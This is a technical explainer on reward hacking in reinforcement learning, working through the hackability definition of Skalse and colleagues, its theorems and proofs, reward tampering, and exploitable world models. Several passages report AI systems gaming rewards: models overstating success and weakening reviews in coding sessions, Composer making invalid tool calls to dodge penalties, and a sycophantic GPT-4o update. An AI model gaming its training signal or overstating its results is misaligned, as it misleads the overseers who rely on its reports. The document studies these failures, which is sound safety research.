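Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each of the eight combinations is a policy, and its value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it includes. In the table, [1, 1, 0] means a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen.

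| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

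Suppose first that the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the designer leaves some rooms out of the proxy. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which omits the kitchen, is unhackable with the true reward. A combination with a higher true value has at least one more room, and ignoring the kitchen lowers its count by at most one, so its proxy value is never below that of the other combination. The proxy [1, 0, 0], which also omits the bedroom, is hackable. It assigns 1 to cleaning only the attic and 0 to cleaning the other two rooms, although the true values are 1 and 2. This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of policies.

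Now suppose the rooms differ in importance, but the designer ignores the differences and uses [1, 1, 1] as the proxy. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the two reward functions are unhackable, because every pair of rooms is truly worth more than any single room, so counting rooms never reverses a ranking. Raising the kitchen's true reward to 3 makes them hackable. The kitchen is then truly worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which total 2.5, but the proxy gives the kitchen 1 and the other two rooms 2. The reward functions become hackable when the kitchen's true reward exceeds 2.5, the sum of the other two.

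Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition for these cases, that a designer can leave out details as long as they together matter less than any single detail that remains, but this condition is not sufficient. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [3, 2.5, 1] and the proxy rewards are [3, 2.5, 0]. The omitted kitchen matters less than either of the other rooms, but the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, by 3 to 2.5, while the true values are 3 and 3.5. The kitchen's true reward must also be no larger than the difference between the attic's and bedroom's rewards.

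"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" reports no simple rule for which rooms a reward function can safely omit. Apparently, one has to check that the two reward functions never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. The number of pairs to check grows quickly with the number of rooms, and ten rooms give 1,024 sets and 523,776 pairs.

### Hackable and hacked

Hackability is a property of two reward functions, whereas hacking happens in a particular training run. R1 and R2 are hackable, but a run that goes straight from π11 to π10 raises the value under both. Hacking occurs only if the run visits π11 and later π00. Skalse and colleagues write that unhackability guarantees no hacking will occur, while hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". DeepSeek's finished model, for example, outperformed 96.3% of human competitors on Codeforces, despite the decline its researchers saw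 in training with the helpfulness score.

How often hacking happens is therefore a question for experiments. The 2022 description by Skalse and colleagues, that people had usually managed to avoid hacking in practice with some care, no longer fits well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many recent cases in language models. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding benchmark. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found high rates of overstated success and of weakened review processes, and classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

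These figures are based on a looser meaning of the term. Rogero counts any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, including cheating on a test after training has ended, and doesn't compare the values of two policies. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Of the studies Rogero cites, one found less hacking in more capable models, and two found more, though each of those two found an exception in one developer's models.

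### Reward tampering

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Everitt and colleagues modelled this in 2017 with a Markov decision process that has a corrupted and an uncorrupted reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that the corrupted reward corresponds exactly to the proxy and the uncorrupted reward to the true reward, so tampering is a special case of reward hacking.

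*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests agents in a grid world called Rocks and Diamonds. The agent earns 1 per step for a diamond and loses 1 for a rock, but flipping a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. A policy that flips the switch and collects rocks ranks higher under the observed reward than one that leaves the switch alone and collects diamonds. The true reward reverses this ranking, so the two reward functions are hackable.

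Hacking doesn't require tampering. The boat that circled to collect power-ups left the scoring system alone, and DeepSeek's scoring model produced its scores in the normal way. Leike and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 to separate tampering from "reward gaming", in which the agent gets an inappropriately high reward without interfering with the process that produces it. Skalse and colleagues consider this boundary imprecise, because a reward function could penalise every kind of tampering if the state recorded its effects. In Rocks and Diamonds, the state could include the switch's position, and a designer could then write a reward table whose rewards don't depend on it.

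Some real cases fall near this boundary. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one from the training of Composer, Cursor's coding model. Composer works by calling tools, such as commands that read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Its behaviour determined whether a score counted, although it had not altered any sensor or stored score. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

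### Washing dishes and solving climate change

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict", and attribute this mainly to its symmetry. Suppose the proxy rewards a robot for washing dishes, while the true reward function covers everything people care about. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty ranks below washing the dishes under the proxy and above it under the true reward, so the two reward functions are hackable. But a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy first, so in practice its training is very unlikely to lower the true reward by moving away from it.

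The reversal in the climate example has the same form as a dangerous one. In every reversed pair, one policy has the higher true value and the other has the higher proxy value, and moving from the first to the second is hacking. The climate example seems harmless only because training would almost never reach the first policy. A definition based only on the policies' values, and not on the probability of reaching each policy, cannot exclude this example.

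Skalse and colleagues reply that behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value can be dangerous if it is simple. Training may find it early, when the results look good and people come to trust the proxy. Further optimisation then raises the proxy value and lowers the true one. With proxy [1, 0, 0], the effect of training on the cleaning robot depends on its initial behaviour. If the robot starts by cleaning nothing, training teaches it to clean the attic, and the true value rises from 0 to 1. If it starts by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, training can lead it to clean only the attic, and the true value falls from 2 to 1.

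This reply justifies counting only some of the pairs that the objection would dismiss. Skalse and colleagues accept that a better measure would weight each sequence of policies by how likely training is to produce it. They also suggest ignoring a reversal unless the true values differ by more than some tolerance ε. With ε = 0.5, the true reward [1, 1.5, 3] and the proxy [1, 1, 1] would count as unhackable, because their only reversal involves true values of 3 and 2.5. R1 and R2 would remain hackable, because the true values in their reversal differ by 2.

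### Judging a single update

Opryshko and colleagues avoid the problem of unlikely policies by defining hacking for one change of policy at a time. Let R be the reward used in training and R* the intended reward. An update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

J(π′) > J(π) under R, but J(π′) < J(π) under R*.

They describe this definition as complementary to that of Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are hackable on a policy set exactly when some update from one policy in the set to another would induce hacking. Unlike hackability, the new definition depends on the direction of the update. For example, with R1 as the intended reward and R2 as the training reward, the update from π11 to π00 induces hacking, but the reverse update does not. The update from π00 to π10 does not induce hacking either.

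If the training reward rises with every update and no update induces hacking, the intended reward never falls during the run. This guarantee requires comparing only consecutive policies, so a policy that training never visits, such as one that solves climate change, is irrelevant. But the guarantee covers only that run, and a different run on the same rewards needs a new check.

Companies often have to judge a single update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version did well in most automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. After release it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. One suspected cause was an additional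 reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case fits the definition of hackability only loosely, because the update changed the reward function as well as the policy, and OpenAI published no reward values for the two versions.

The intended reward is unknown during training, so Opryshko and colleagues replace it with an estimate. Before the agent learns from a surprising new observation, their method simulates further training with and without it, estimates the value of both resulting policies, and discards the observation if including it gives the lower estimate. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, accepting an observation lowers the resulting policy's true value by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, since each of the two estimates can be wrong by ε.

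In seven simulated environments, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward, while standard agents hacked. One variant of a box-moving task included a tile that gave an undeserved 5 points but didn't interfere with moving the box. The method accepted every observation there, which is correct under the single-update definition because collecting the points did no harm.

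The method needs initial data free of hacking, and its estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate. Its test also differs from the definition because it compares two simulated futures with each other, not with the current policy. An observation can therefore pass even if both futures are worse than the current policy. Small losses of up to 2ε could add up over many accepted observations.

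## Why randomised policies rule out useful unhackable proxies

A designer who cannot write down the true reward function might use a coarser one that treats some unequal options as equal but never reverses a ranking. Such proxies exist among ordinary functions of one variable. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post about the paper by Skalse and colleagues, gives the example of tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that always rises, and max(0, x), which is flat for negative x and then rises. Any change in x that raises max(0, x) also raises tanh(x), so max(0, x) would be a safe proxy for tanh(x).

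Value functions, however, are linear in the visit counts, so they cannot be flat in one part of the polytope and sloped in another. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent moving along a line. The true reward is a bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that is high near the peak and low elsewhere. Suppose that three positions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never reverses the order of two positions. But an agent at B can also move to A or C with equal probability. Moving gives an average true reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for staying, but the proxy ranks staying higher, at 1 compared with 0.5. Giving B and C the same proxy reward changes how much better each is than A, and those differences affect the ranking once the agent randomises.

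### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general (Theorem 1). In any environment, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if every small enough change to the action probabilities of any policy in the set gives another policy in the set.

Because the set of all stationary policies contains an open set, a non-trivial true reward function is unhackable over all stationary policies only with equivalent or trivial reward functions (Corollary 1). Neither kind helps the designer, since an equivalent proxy must order every policy correctly and a trivial one gives training nothing to optimise.

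R1 and R3 never conflict on the four deterministic policies, but they are not equivalent, so they must conflict on some pair of randomised policies. Very little randomness is enough, such as a version of π00 that chooses action 1 in state 0 with a small probability but still always chooses action 0 in state 1.

| Policy | J under R1 | J under R3 |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| π00, but action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.51 |
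| π00, but action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.1 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| π01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With probability 0.05, the altered policy beats π01 under R1, by 1.29 to 1.00, but loses to it under R3, by 1.51 to 2.00. This happens because π00 and π01 tie under R1. Leaving state 0 more often raises the value under both reward functions. Under R1 any increase breaks the tie, but under R3 the policy starts 1 below π01 and reaches the same value only at probability 0.1. At every probability between 0 and 0.1, the two reward functions therefore rank the altered policy and π01 in opposite orders. In the drawing of visit counts, the policies ranked in opposite orders relative to π01 fill a thin triangle along the bottom side, with one fourteenth of the quadrilateral's area.

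### Proof for policies with memory

The theorem is easier to prove if the policy set includes history-dependent policies, because the agent can then toss a coin before it starts acting and remember the result. Let R and R′ be unhackable and non-trivial on this larger set.

1. R and R′ share a best policy. Among the policies that are best under R, take one with the highest value under R′ and call it a. If another policy b had a higher value than a under R′, then b could not be best under R, so R and R′ would rank a and b in opposite ways. The same reasoning gives a shared worst policy.
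2. Let π_λ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin before the start, then follows the shared best policy with probability λ and the shared worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its value rises at a constant rate from the lowest possible to the highest, under both R and R′.
3. Any policy π therefore ties with exactly one of these mixtures under R, say at λ = α, and with exactly one under R′, say at λ = β.
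4. If α is less than β, the mixture halfway between them beats π under R and loses to π under R′, which contradicts unhackability. If α is greater than β, the reverse happens. So α = β.

Every policy is therefore the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both reward functions, so the two orderings are identical.

Under both R1 and R3, π10 is the best policy and π00 is the worst. Values range from 1 to 5 under R1 and from 1 to 8 under R3. If each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, π01 is at 0 under R1 and at 1/7 under R3. A mixture that follows π10 with probability 1/14 and π00 otherwise is at 1/14 on both scales, halfway between those two positions. Its value is 1.29 under R1 and 1.50 under R3, compared with 1 and 2 for π01, so the mixture is better than π01 under R1 but worse under R3.

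These are almost the values of the altered π00 in the table, because the mixture's stationary counterpart, which has the same visit counts, takes action 1 in state 0 with probability 2/41, or about 0.049. Skalse and colleagues write that the coin-toss argument does not apply to stationary policies, because the mixtures are usually not stationary. Replacing each mixture with its stationary counterpart repairs the argument on the set of all stationary policies. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* proves that this counterpart always exists. The repair can fail on smaller sets, because the counterparts may lie outside them.

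### Proof for any set that contains an open set

For smaller open sets, the proof has to work locally, starting from any policy in the set. The lemma that matches policies to visit counts implies that any small enough change to that policy's counts, in a direction the flow constraints allow, gives the counts of another policy in the set.

Let g be the direction in which the value under R increases fastest, and g′ the same for R′, both scaled to length 1. These directions exist because neither reward function is trivial. Moving a little way in the direction g − g′ changes the value under R in proportion to 1 − ⟨g, g′⟩ and the value under R′ in proportion to ⟨g, g′⟩ − 1. If g and g′ differ, ⟨g, g′⟩ is less than 1, so the value under R rises and the value under R′ falls. If g = g′, one value is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant over the whole polytope, so the reward functions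 are equivalent.

In the drawing, g points straight up for R1 and up and slightly to the left for R3. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives one that points to the right and slightly up. If we start at the policy that tosses a fair coin at every step and go in roughly that direction, we reach a policy that moves from state 0 with probability 0.47 and from state 1 with probability 0.70. This change raises the value under R1 from 3 to 3.08 and lowers the value under R3 from 5 to 4.91.

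Skalse and colleagues instead start with two policies anywhere in the set that tie under R, and a third policy inside the open set. They shrink the triangle formed by the three lists of visit counts towards the third policy until it fits inside the open region. Because value is linear in visit counts, the two shrunken points still tie under R. Inside the region, the surfaces of equal value under R and R′ must coincide, or some neighbouring policy would give a reversal. The shrunken points therefore tie under R′ as well, and so do the original policies. The size of the open set doesn't matter, because agreement on even a tiny region of randomised policies implies agreement on every policy in the set.

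### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Some reversals involve policies that no competent training algorithm would produce, but the theorem can still apply when such policies are excluded. Skalse and colleagues state in Corollary 2 that it applies to two restricted sets of policies. The first contains only policies whose value is within some fixed amount of the best. The second contains only policies that, in each state, give some action at least a fixed probability below 1, such as 0.95.

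Both sets contain an open set. To find one, take an optimal deterministic policy and replace its chosen action with a uniformly random one a small fraction of the time. The result takes every action with positive probability, and if the fraction is small enough, the policy and all its close neighbours meet the restriction. (The printed proof for nearly deterministic policies asks for a fraction above the probability threshold, but the argument needs a small one.)

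The conflict between R1 and R3 in the table involves only policies that give some action a probability of at least 0.95 in each state. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't remove the conflict. If the altered π00 takes action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.001, its value is 1.006 under R1 and 1.010 under R3, while the value of π01 is still 1 under R1 and 2 under R3.

For near-optimal policies, consider two small departures from π10, which is best under both reward functions:

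| Policy | J under R1 | J under R3 |
|---|---|---|
| stays in state 0 with probability 0.03, otherwise like π10 | 4.92 | 7.86 |
| stays in state 1 with probability 0.07, otherwise like π10 | 4.90 | 7.90 |

Both policies are within 0.1 of the maximum of 5 under R1, but the two reward functions rank them in opposite ways. Staying in state 0 reduces the return twice as much as staying in state 1 under R1, and 3.5 times as much under R3. The second policy errs a little over twice as often as the first, so it is worse under R1 and better under R3. Arbitrarily close to the optimum, there are pairs of policies in which one makes the smaller mistake between 2 and 3.5 times as often as the other makes the larger one.

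*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* notes that the theorem also covers the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. A finite set contains no open set, so *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* can guarantee unhackability on its set of two policies without contradicting the theorem. One of the two is the best policy under the corrected proxy, so its proxy value is at least as high as the other's, and a separate theorem in the same paper shows that its true value is also at least as high.

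### Equivalent is broader than proportional

Later papers often state the theorem too narrowly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) write in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy can be unhackable only if it is "a multiple of the true reward". The theorem requires the proxy to be equivalent to the true reward function, and equivalence also permits potential shaping and redistribution over next states. For example, the shaped version of R1, [−1, 1; 3, 1], is unhackable with R1 on every policy set but is not a multiple of R1, because it has −1 where R1 has 0.

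The original paper's abstract also wrongly states that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent pairs, and "constant" is narrower than "trivial". For example, the table [−1, −2; 1, 0], which is just the shaping term added to R1, has four different entries but gives every policy a value of −1.

The correction matters to a designer who wants to speed up learning, because potential shaping can never make an unhackable proxy hackable. However, the correction doesn't make the proxy much easier to specify. In the two-state example, a proxy equivalent to R1 must still make one mistake lose exactly twice as much reward as the other. With 20 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 80 entries, and subtracting 20 for the potentials and one for the scale leaves 59 numbers that must be exact. Laidlaw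 and colleagues are therefore right that the requirement is too restrictive in practice, even though they misdescribe it.

### A proof that covers wrong models of the world

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can go wrong even when its reward function is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether two transition functions, the real one and the agent's, can be non-equivalent and still never rank two policies in strictly opposite ways. The proofs above do not apply here, because a policy's visit counts depend on the transition function, so there is no single polytope on which both value functions are linear.

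The paper therefore works with the action probabilities themselves. The value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in these probabilities, so it has a gradient, which lists its rate of change as each probability varies. In the two-state example, p and q are again the probabilities of moving from state 0 and from state 1. At p = q = 0.5, the gradient is (3, 1) under R1 and (5.5, 0.5) under R3. The proof compares the two gradients at each policy in the open set.

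- If they lie along different lines, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other. In the example, any small change works that raises q by between 3 and 11 times as much as it lowers p.
- If they point in exactly opposite directions, following either gradient has this effect.
- If they point in the same direction at every policy in the open set, the two value functions are equivalent on the whole policy set.

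The last case takes the most work. Two gradients lie along the same line exactly when a certain determinant is 0. This determinant is also a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if it is 0 throughout an open set, it is 0 everywhere. The gradients therefore lie along the same line at every fully random policy. Neither gradient is zero at any such policy, so they cannot switch from pointing in the same direction to pointing in opposite directions.

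It remains to show that the two value functions order policies the same way. Any two fully random policies that tie under the first value function can be joined by a path of fully random policies with that same value. Since the gradients are parallel, the second value is also constant along this path. Policies that tie under one value function therefore tie under the other, and moving to a higher value of the first always raises the second. Because both value functions are continuous, the result also holds for policies that give some actions probability 0.

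The argument works regardless of where the two value functions come from. When they come from two reward functions in one environment, it gives Theorem 1. It also covers two transition functions with the same reward function, proving that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, including the sets of near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies.

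For an example, give the agent the correct reward function R1 but a model in which an attempt to move from state 0 fails one time in ten. The model ranks the four deterministic policies correctly, including the tie between π00 and π01. It makes a mistake with a randomised policy:

| Policy | J in the real environment | J in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| π11 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| moves from state 0 with probability 0.41 and always from state 1 | 3.04 | 3.02 |

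Non-equivalent unhackable reward functions exist on nearly all finite policy sets, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for transition functions. The paper presents this as bad news, though its counterexample is harmless. The reward there is 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1, and the policies are π01, π00 and π10. Whatever the transition probabilities, π01 earns the reward at every step, π10 never does and π00 falls in between. All models are therefore equivalent on this policy set and rank the three policies correctly, so using any of them won't lead the agent to prefer a worse policy.

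### The safe horizon

An agent's model is never exact, so it is of limited use to know that any non-equivalent model is exploitable without knowing roughly how large the reversals in policy ranking are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition functions ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, with values that differ by more than ε under both functions.

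Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h stand for 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible value of a policy. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured by the total probability that it puts on the wrong next states. In the example above δ is 0.1. A sharp form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, says that switching from one transition function to the other changes the value of any policy by at most

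B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If one policy's value is more than ε above another's under one transition function and more than ε below it under the other, the two values must together shift by more than 2ε. Their combined shift is at most 2B, so when the order reverses, the gap between them cannot exceed B under both transition functions.

B is always less than h²δ, which is easier to remember. For γ = 0.9, h is 10 and this simpler limit is 100δ. A model with an error of 0.01 could therefore cause reversals of up to about 1, or 0.83 by the exact formula, where values range from 0 to 10. For γ = 0.99, the simpler limit is 10,000δ. With the same error, it equals 100, which is the entire range of values, so it no longer rules out any reversal. The exact formula gives about 50.

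Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon, the largest h for which the theorem excludes reversals larger than ε:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11, so the agent can use any discount factor up to about 0.91. The formula is exact in that some two-state environments have reversals that reach the limit.

Most reversals are probably much smaller than the limit. For the agent with the faulty model, where γ is 0.5 and rewards go up to 3, the limit is about 0.55, and the reversal in the table has differences of 0.04 and 0.03. The paper also reports two exploitable pairs found by a computer search in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. The largest reversal was 0.66 for the pair with δ = 0.81, where the limit is 8.79, and 4.35 for the pair with δ = 0.64, where the limit is 8.52. The more accurate model caused the larger reversal, so δ alone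 is a poor guide to the size of a reversal.

The definition also limits only the smaller of the two differences, so an agent might gain almost nothing according to its model and lose more than ε in reality. The simulation lemma still limits that loss to at most 2B.

### From the existence of a reversal to hacking in training

Theorem 1 proves that a reversal exists, but the reversal can be very small. If the 2 in R1 is changed to 2.001, the new reward function is hackable with R1 on the set of all stationary policies. Yet no policy's value changes by more than 0.001, and in any reversal the gain under one reward function and the loss under the other add up to at most 0.001. Other reversals combine a small gain with a large loss. With R1 as the proxy and R3 as the true reward function, moving from π01 to the altered π00 with probability 0.001 raises the proxy value by 0.006 and lowers the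 true value by 0.99. Theorem 1 applies equally to both cases, and grading their severity requires a measure of the distance between reward functions.

The theorem also does not imply that training will find a reversal. A direct calculation shows that the gradients for R1 and R3 are less than 90 degrees apart for all values of p and q. An algorithm that adjusts p and q by small steps along either gradient therefore raises the value under both reward functions until it reaches π10, wherever it starts. It never hacks the pair, even though the pair is hackable. Algorithms that adjust action probabilities through a softmax function, as many do, might hack it, because softmax slows down changes to probabilities near 0 or 1. Starting from p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, such an algorithm trained on R1 at first raises q about 20 times as fast as p, which briefly lowers the value under R3.

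*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true value. The researchers sampled grid worlds, trees and random environments, drew a random true reward function for each, and built proxies by blending it with a second random one. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and the true value fell below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Nearly all the pairs were hackable, because two reward functions drawn in this way are almost never equivalent, yet in about four fifths of cases no such drop occurred. The percentage depends on the mix of environments and on the use of random rewards, which nobody would choose as proxies. Hacking was more frequent with hand-written proxies, occurring in 5 of 9 settings in the 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues that Skalse and colleagues cite.

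Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability follows from the theorem, since a reward function learned from finite data will almost never have every ratio exactly right. The claim about safety goes further than the theorem, because it depends on how large the reversals are and which policies training reaches. Whether or not that claim is true, their practical advice holds. If the two reward functions alone cannot guarantee safety, the guarantee has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimisation, and they recommend training in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment.

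## Unhackable pairs and simplifications on finite policy sets

On the four deterministic policies, R1 and R3 are neither equivalent nor trivial, yet they never rank two policies in opposite orders. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which applies only to policy sets that contain an open set, and no finite set does. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist on nearly every finite policy set, including sets of randomised policies.

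### Turning a preference into a tie

Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that for any reward function R and any finite policy set containing two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial reward function is unhackable with R but not equivalent to it. A 2026 correction adds the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line.

If R is trivial, any non-trivial reward function will do. Otherwise, the proof has three steps.

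1. Change R gradually into −R, which reverses every strict preference, along a path that avoids all trivial reward functions.
2. Policy values change continuously along the path, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. Stop at the first point where a strict preference of R becomes a tie.
3. At this point no preference has reversed, so the new reward function is unhackable with R. It ties two policies that R does not, so it is not equivalent to R. It is non-trivial because the path avoids trivial reward functions.

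In the drawing of visit counts, this rotates the arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. For R1 the arrow points straight up. Turning it 45 degrees clockwise makes π00 and π11 tie. The table [0, 2; 2, 0], which gives a reward of 2 for moving and 0 for staying, has this direction. It gives π00, π01, π11 and π10 the values 1, 0, 1 and 4, compared with 1, 1, 3 and 5 under R1. The new table ties π11 with π00, which R1 ranks lower, and ranks π00 above π01, although R1 ties them. No pair reverses.

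The second step needs a finite set of policies, because only a finite set guarantees that some pair ties first. If the set contains an open set, some policies have values so close together that any turn of the arrow, however small, reverses the order of at least one pair.

### Why the policies must not lie on one line

Suppose the set contains only π00 and π11, with R1 as the true reward function. A proxy that ranks π11 higher is equivalent to R1, one that ranks π00 higher is hackable with R1, and one that ties them is trivial. So, contrary to Theorem 2, no non-trivial proxy is unhackable with R1 but not equivalent to it, even though the two policies have different visit counts.

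The proof fails at its first step. A reward function is trivial on {π00, π11} exactly when

R(0,1) + 3 · R(1,1) = 3 · R(0,0) + R(1,0).

This is a single equation in four rewards, and its solutions divide the space of reward functions in two. R1 is on one side and −R1 is on the other, so every path between them passes through a trivial reward function. Adding a third policy that is not on the line through the first two adds a second equation. A path can then go around the trivial reward functions, as it could go around a pole in a room.

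*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found this gap and proved that the same failure occurs for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line. Value changes at a constant rate along a line, so a reward function can only rank the policies in their order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equal. One example is the three policies that never leave state 0 and move from state 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight because most policy sets meet the extra condition, but it matters when comparing only two policies, such as a model before and after an update.

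### Twelve orderings out of 24

Four policies can be ranked without ties in 4! = 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings in the two-state example. In the drawing, two policies tie when the arrow is perpendicular to the line through their points. Four policies form six pairs, and no two of the six lines are parallel, so each pair ties at its own two opposite directions of the arrow. These 12 directions cut the circle into 12 sectors, and the ranking stays the same within each sector.

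Starting from R3 and turning the arrow clockwise through half a circle gives these rankings:

| Ranking in the sector | Pair that ties at the sector's end |
|---|---|
| π00 < π01 < π11 < π10 (R3) | π00 and π01 (R1) |
| π01 < π00 < π11 < π10 | π00 and π11 |
| π01 < π11 < π00 < π10 | π01 and π11 (R2) |
| π11 < π01 < π00 < π10 | π00 and π10 |
| π11 < π01 < π10 < π00 | π01 and π10 |
| π11 < π10 < π01 < π00 | π11 and π10 |

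The next sector has the reverse of R3's ranking, and the other half of the circle contains the reverses of all six rankings. R1 and R2 lie on boundaries between sectors because each ranks two policies equally.

Geometers call a ranking of points by a linear function a sweep. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, trace the study of sweeps in the plane to Perrin in 1882. They describe the rule visible in the table, that each pair reverses order exactly once in every half-turn. Since n points in a plane form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, they have at most n(n − 1) rankings without ties. Ten policies in the two-state environment therefore have at most 90 such rankings, out of more than 3.6 million possible orderings.

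Twelve is therefore the maximum for four policies in a plane. If they formed a parallelogram, any reward function that tied the two policies on one side would also tie the two on the opposite side, and only eight rankings would be possible. Padrol and Philippe note that every ranking is possible when the points are affinely independent, meaning that each new point adds a dimension. Three policies that are not on one line meet this condition, so reward functions can rank them in all six ways. Four policies would need three dimensions to meet it, and the polytope in the two-state example has only two.

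*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the hackability paper, reports 24 achievable orderings in this environment. This total, which equals 4! only by coincidence, consists of the 12 sectors and the 12 boundaries between them.

The sectors also determine how accurate a proxy must be. R3's sector, including its boundaries, contains the reward functions for which the penalty for staying in state 0 is at least twice the penalty for staying in state 1 and neither penalty is negative. On the four deterministic policies, all of these are unhackable with R3. The true ratio of the penalties is 3.5, but a designer who knows only that it is above 2 can use a proxy with a ratio of 3, 5 or 100.

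### Simplification and refinement

Unhackability treats the two reward functions alike, but a designer usually thinks of the proxy as a coarser version of the true reward function. Simplification makes this precise. R′ is a simplification of R on a policy set if it meets three conditions:

- Whenever J(π) < J(π′) under R, J(π) ≤ J(π′) under R′.
- Whenever π and π′ tie under R, they also tie under R′.
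- At least one pair that R does not tie has equal values under R′.

R is then a refinement of R′. If R′ gives every policy in the set the same value, it is a trivial simplification.

R1 simplifies R3 on the deterministic policies because it ties π00 with π01 and keeps R3's other preferences. The table [0, 2; 2, 0] is unhackable with R1 but does not simplify it, because it breaks R1's tie between π00 and π01. Two reward functions can also be unhackable when neither simplifies the other, as with the proxies [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] for the cleaning robot.

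If the proxy is a simplification, any change that increases the proxy value also increases the true value. If the proxy is only known to be unhackable, such a change is guaranteed only not to reduce the true value, so training may favor one policy over another when both have the same true value. Neither guarantee applies when the proxy value stays the same.

Unlike unhackability, simplification is also transitive. If R″ simplifies R′ and R′ simplifies R, then R″ simplifies R, so a designer can simplify repeatedly and check each version only against the one before. Skalse and colleagues note that two simplifications of the same reward function are always unhackable with each other. Two refinements of the same reward function can be hackable with each other, as are R3 and R1 + 0.1 · R2, which both refine R1.

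In the two-state example, each ranking without ties has exactly two non-trivial simplifications, one at each boundary of its sector. A different pair of policies ties at each boundary, although Skalse and colleagues' statement that "exactly two policies" can be tied in each ranking could be read as allowing only one pair. For R3, one boundary is R1. At the other, π11 ties with π10. The table [2, 6; 0, 2] produces this tie, giving π00, π01, π11 and π10 values of 3, 4, 6 and 6.

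Being neighbours in the ranking is not enough for two policies to tie. π01 and π11 are neighbours under R3, but no non-trivial simplification of R3 ties them. If both have value v, the equation that links the four policy values becomes

J(π10) − v = 2 · (J(π00) − v).

π00 and π10 must then both be above v, both below it or both equal to it. R3 ranks π00 below the tied pair and π10 above it, so only a trivial simplification remains.

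### A test for simplifications

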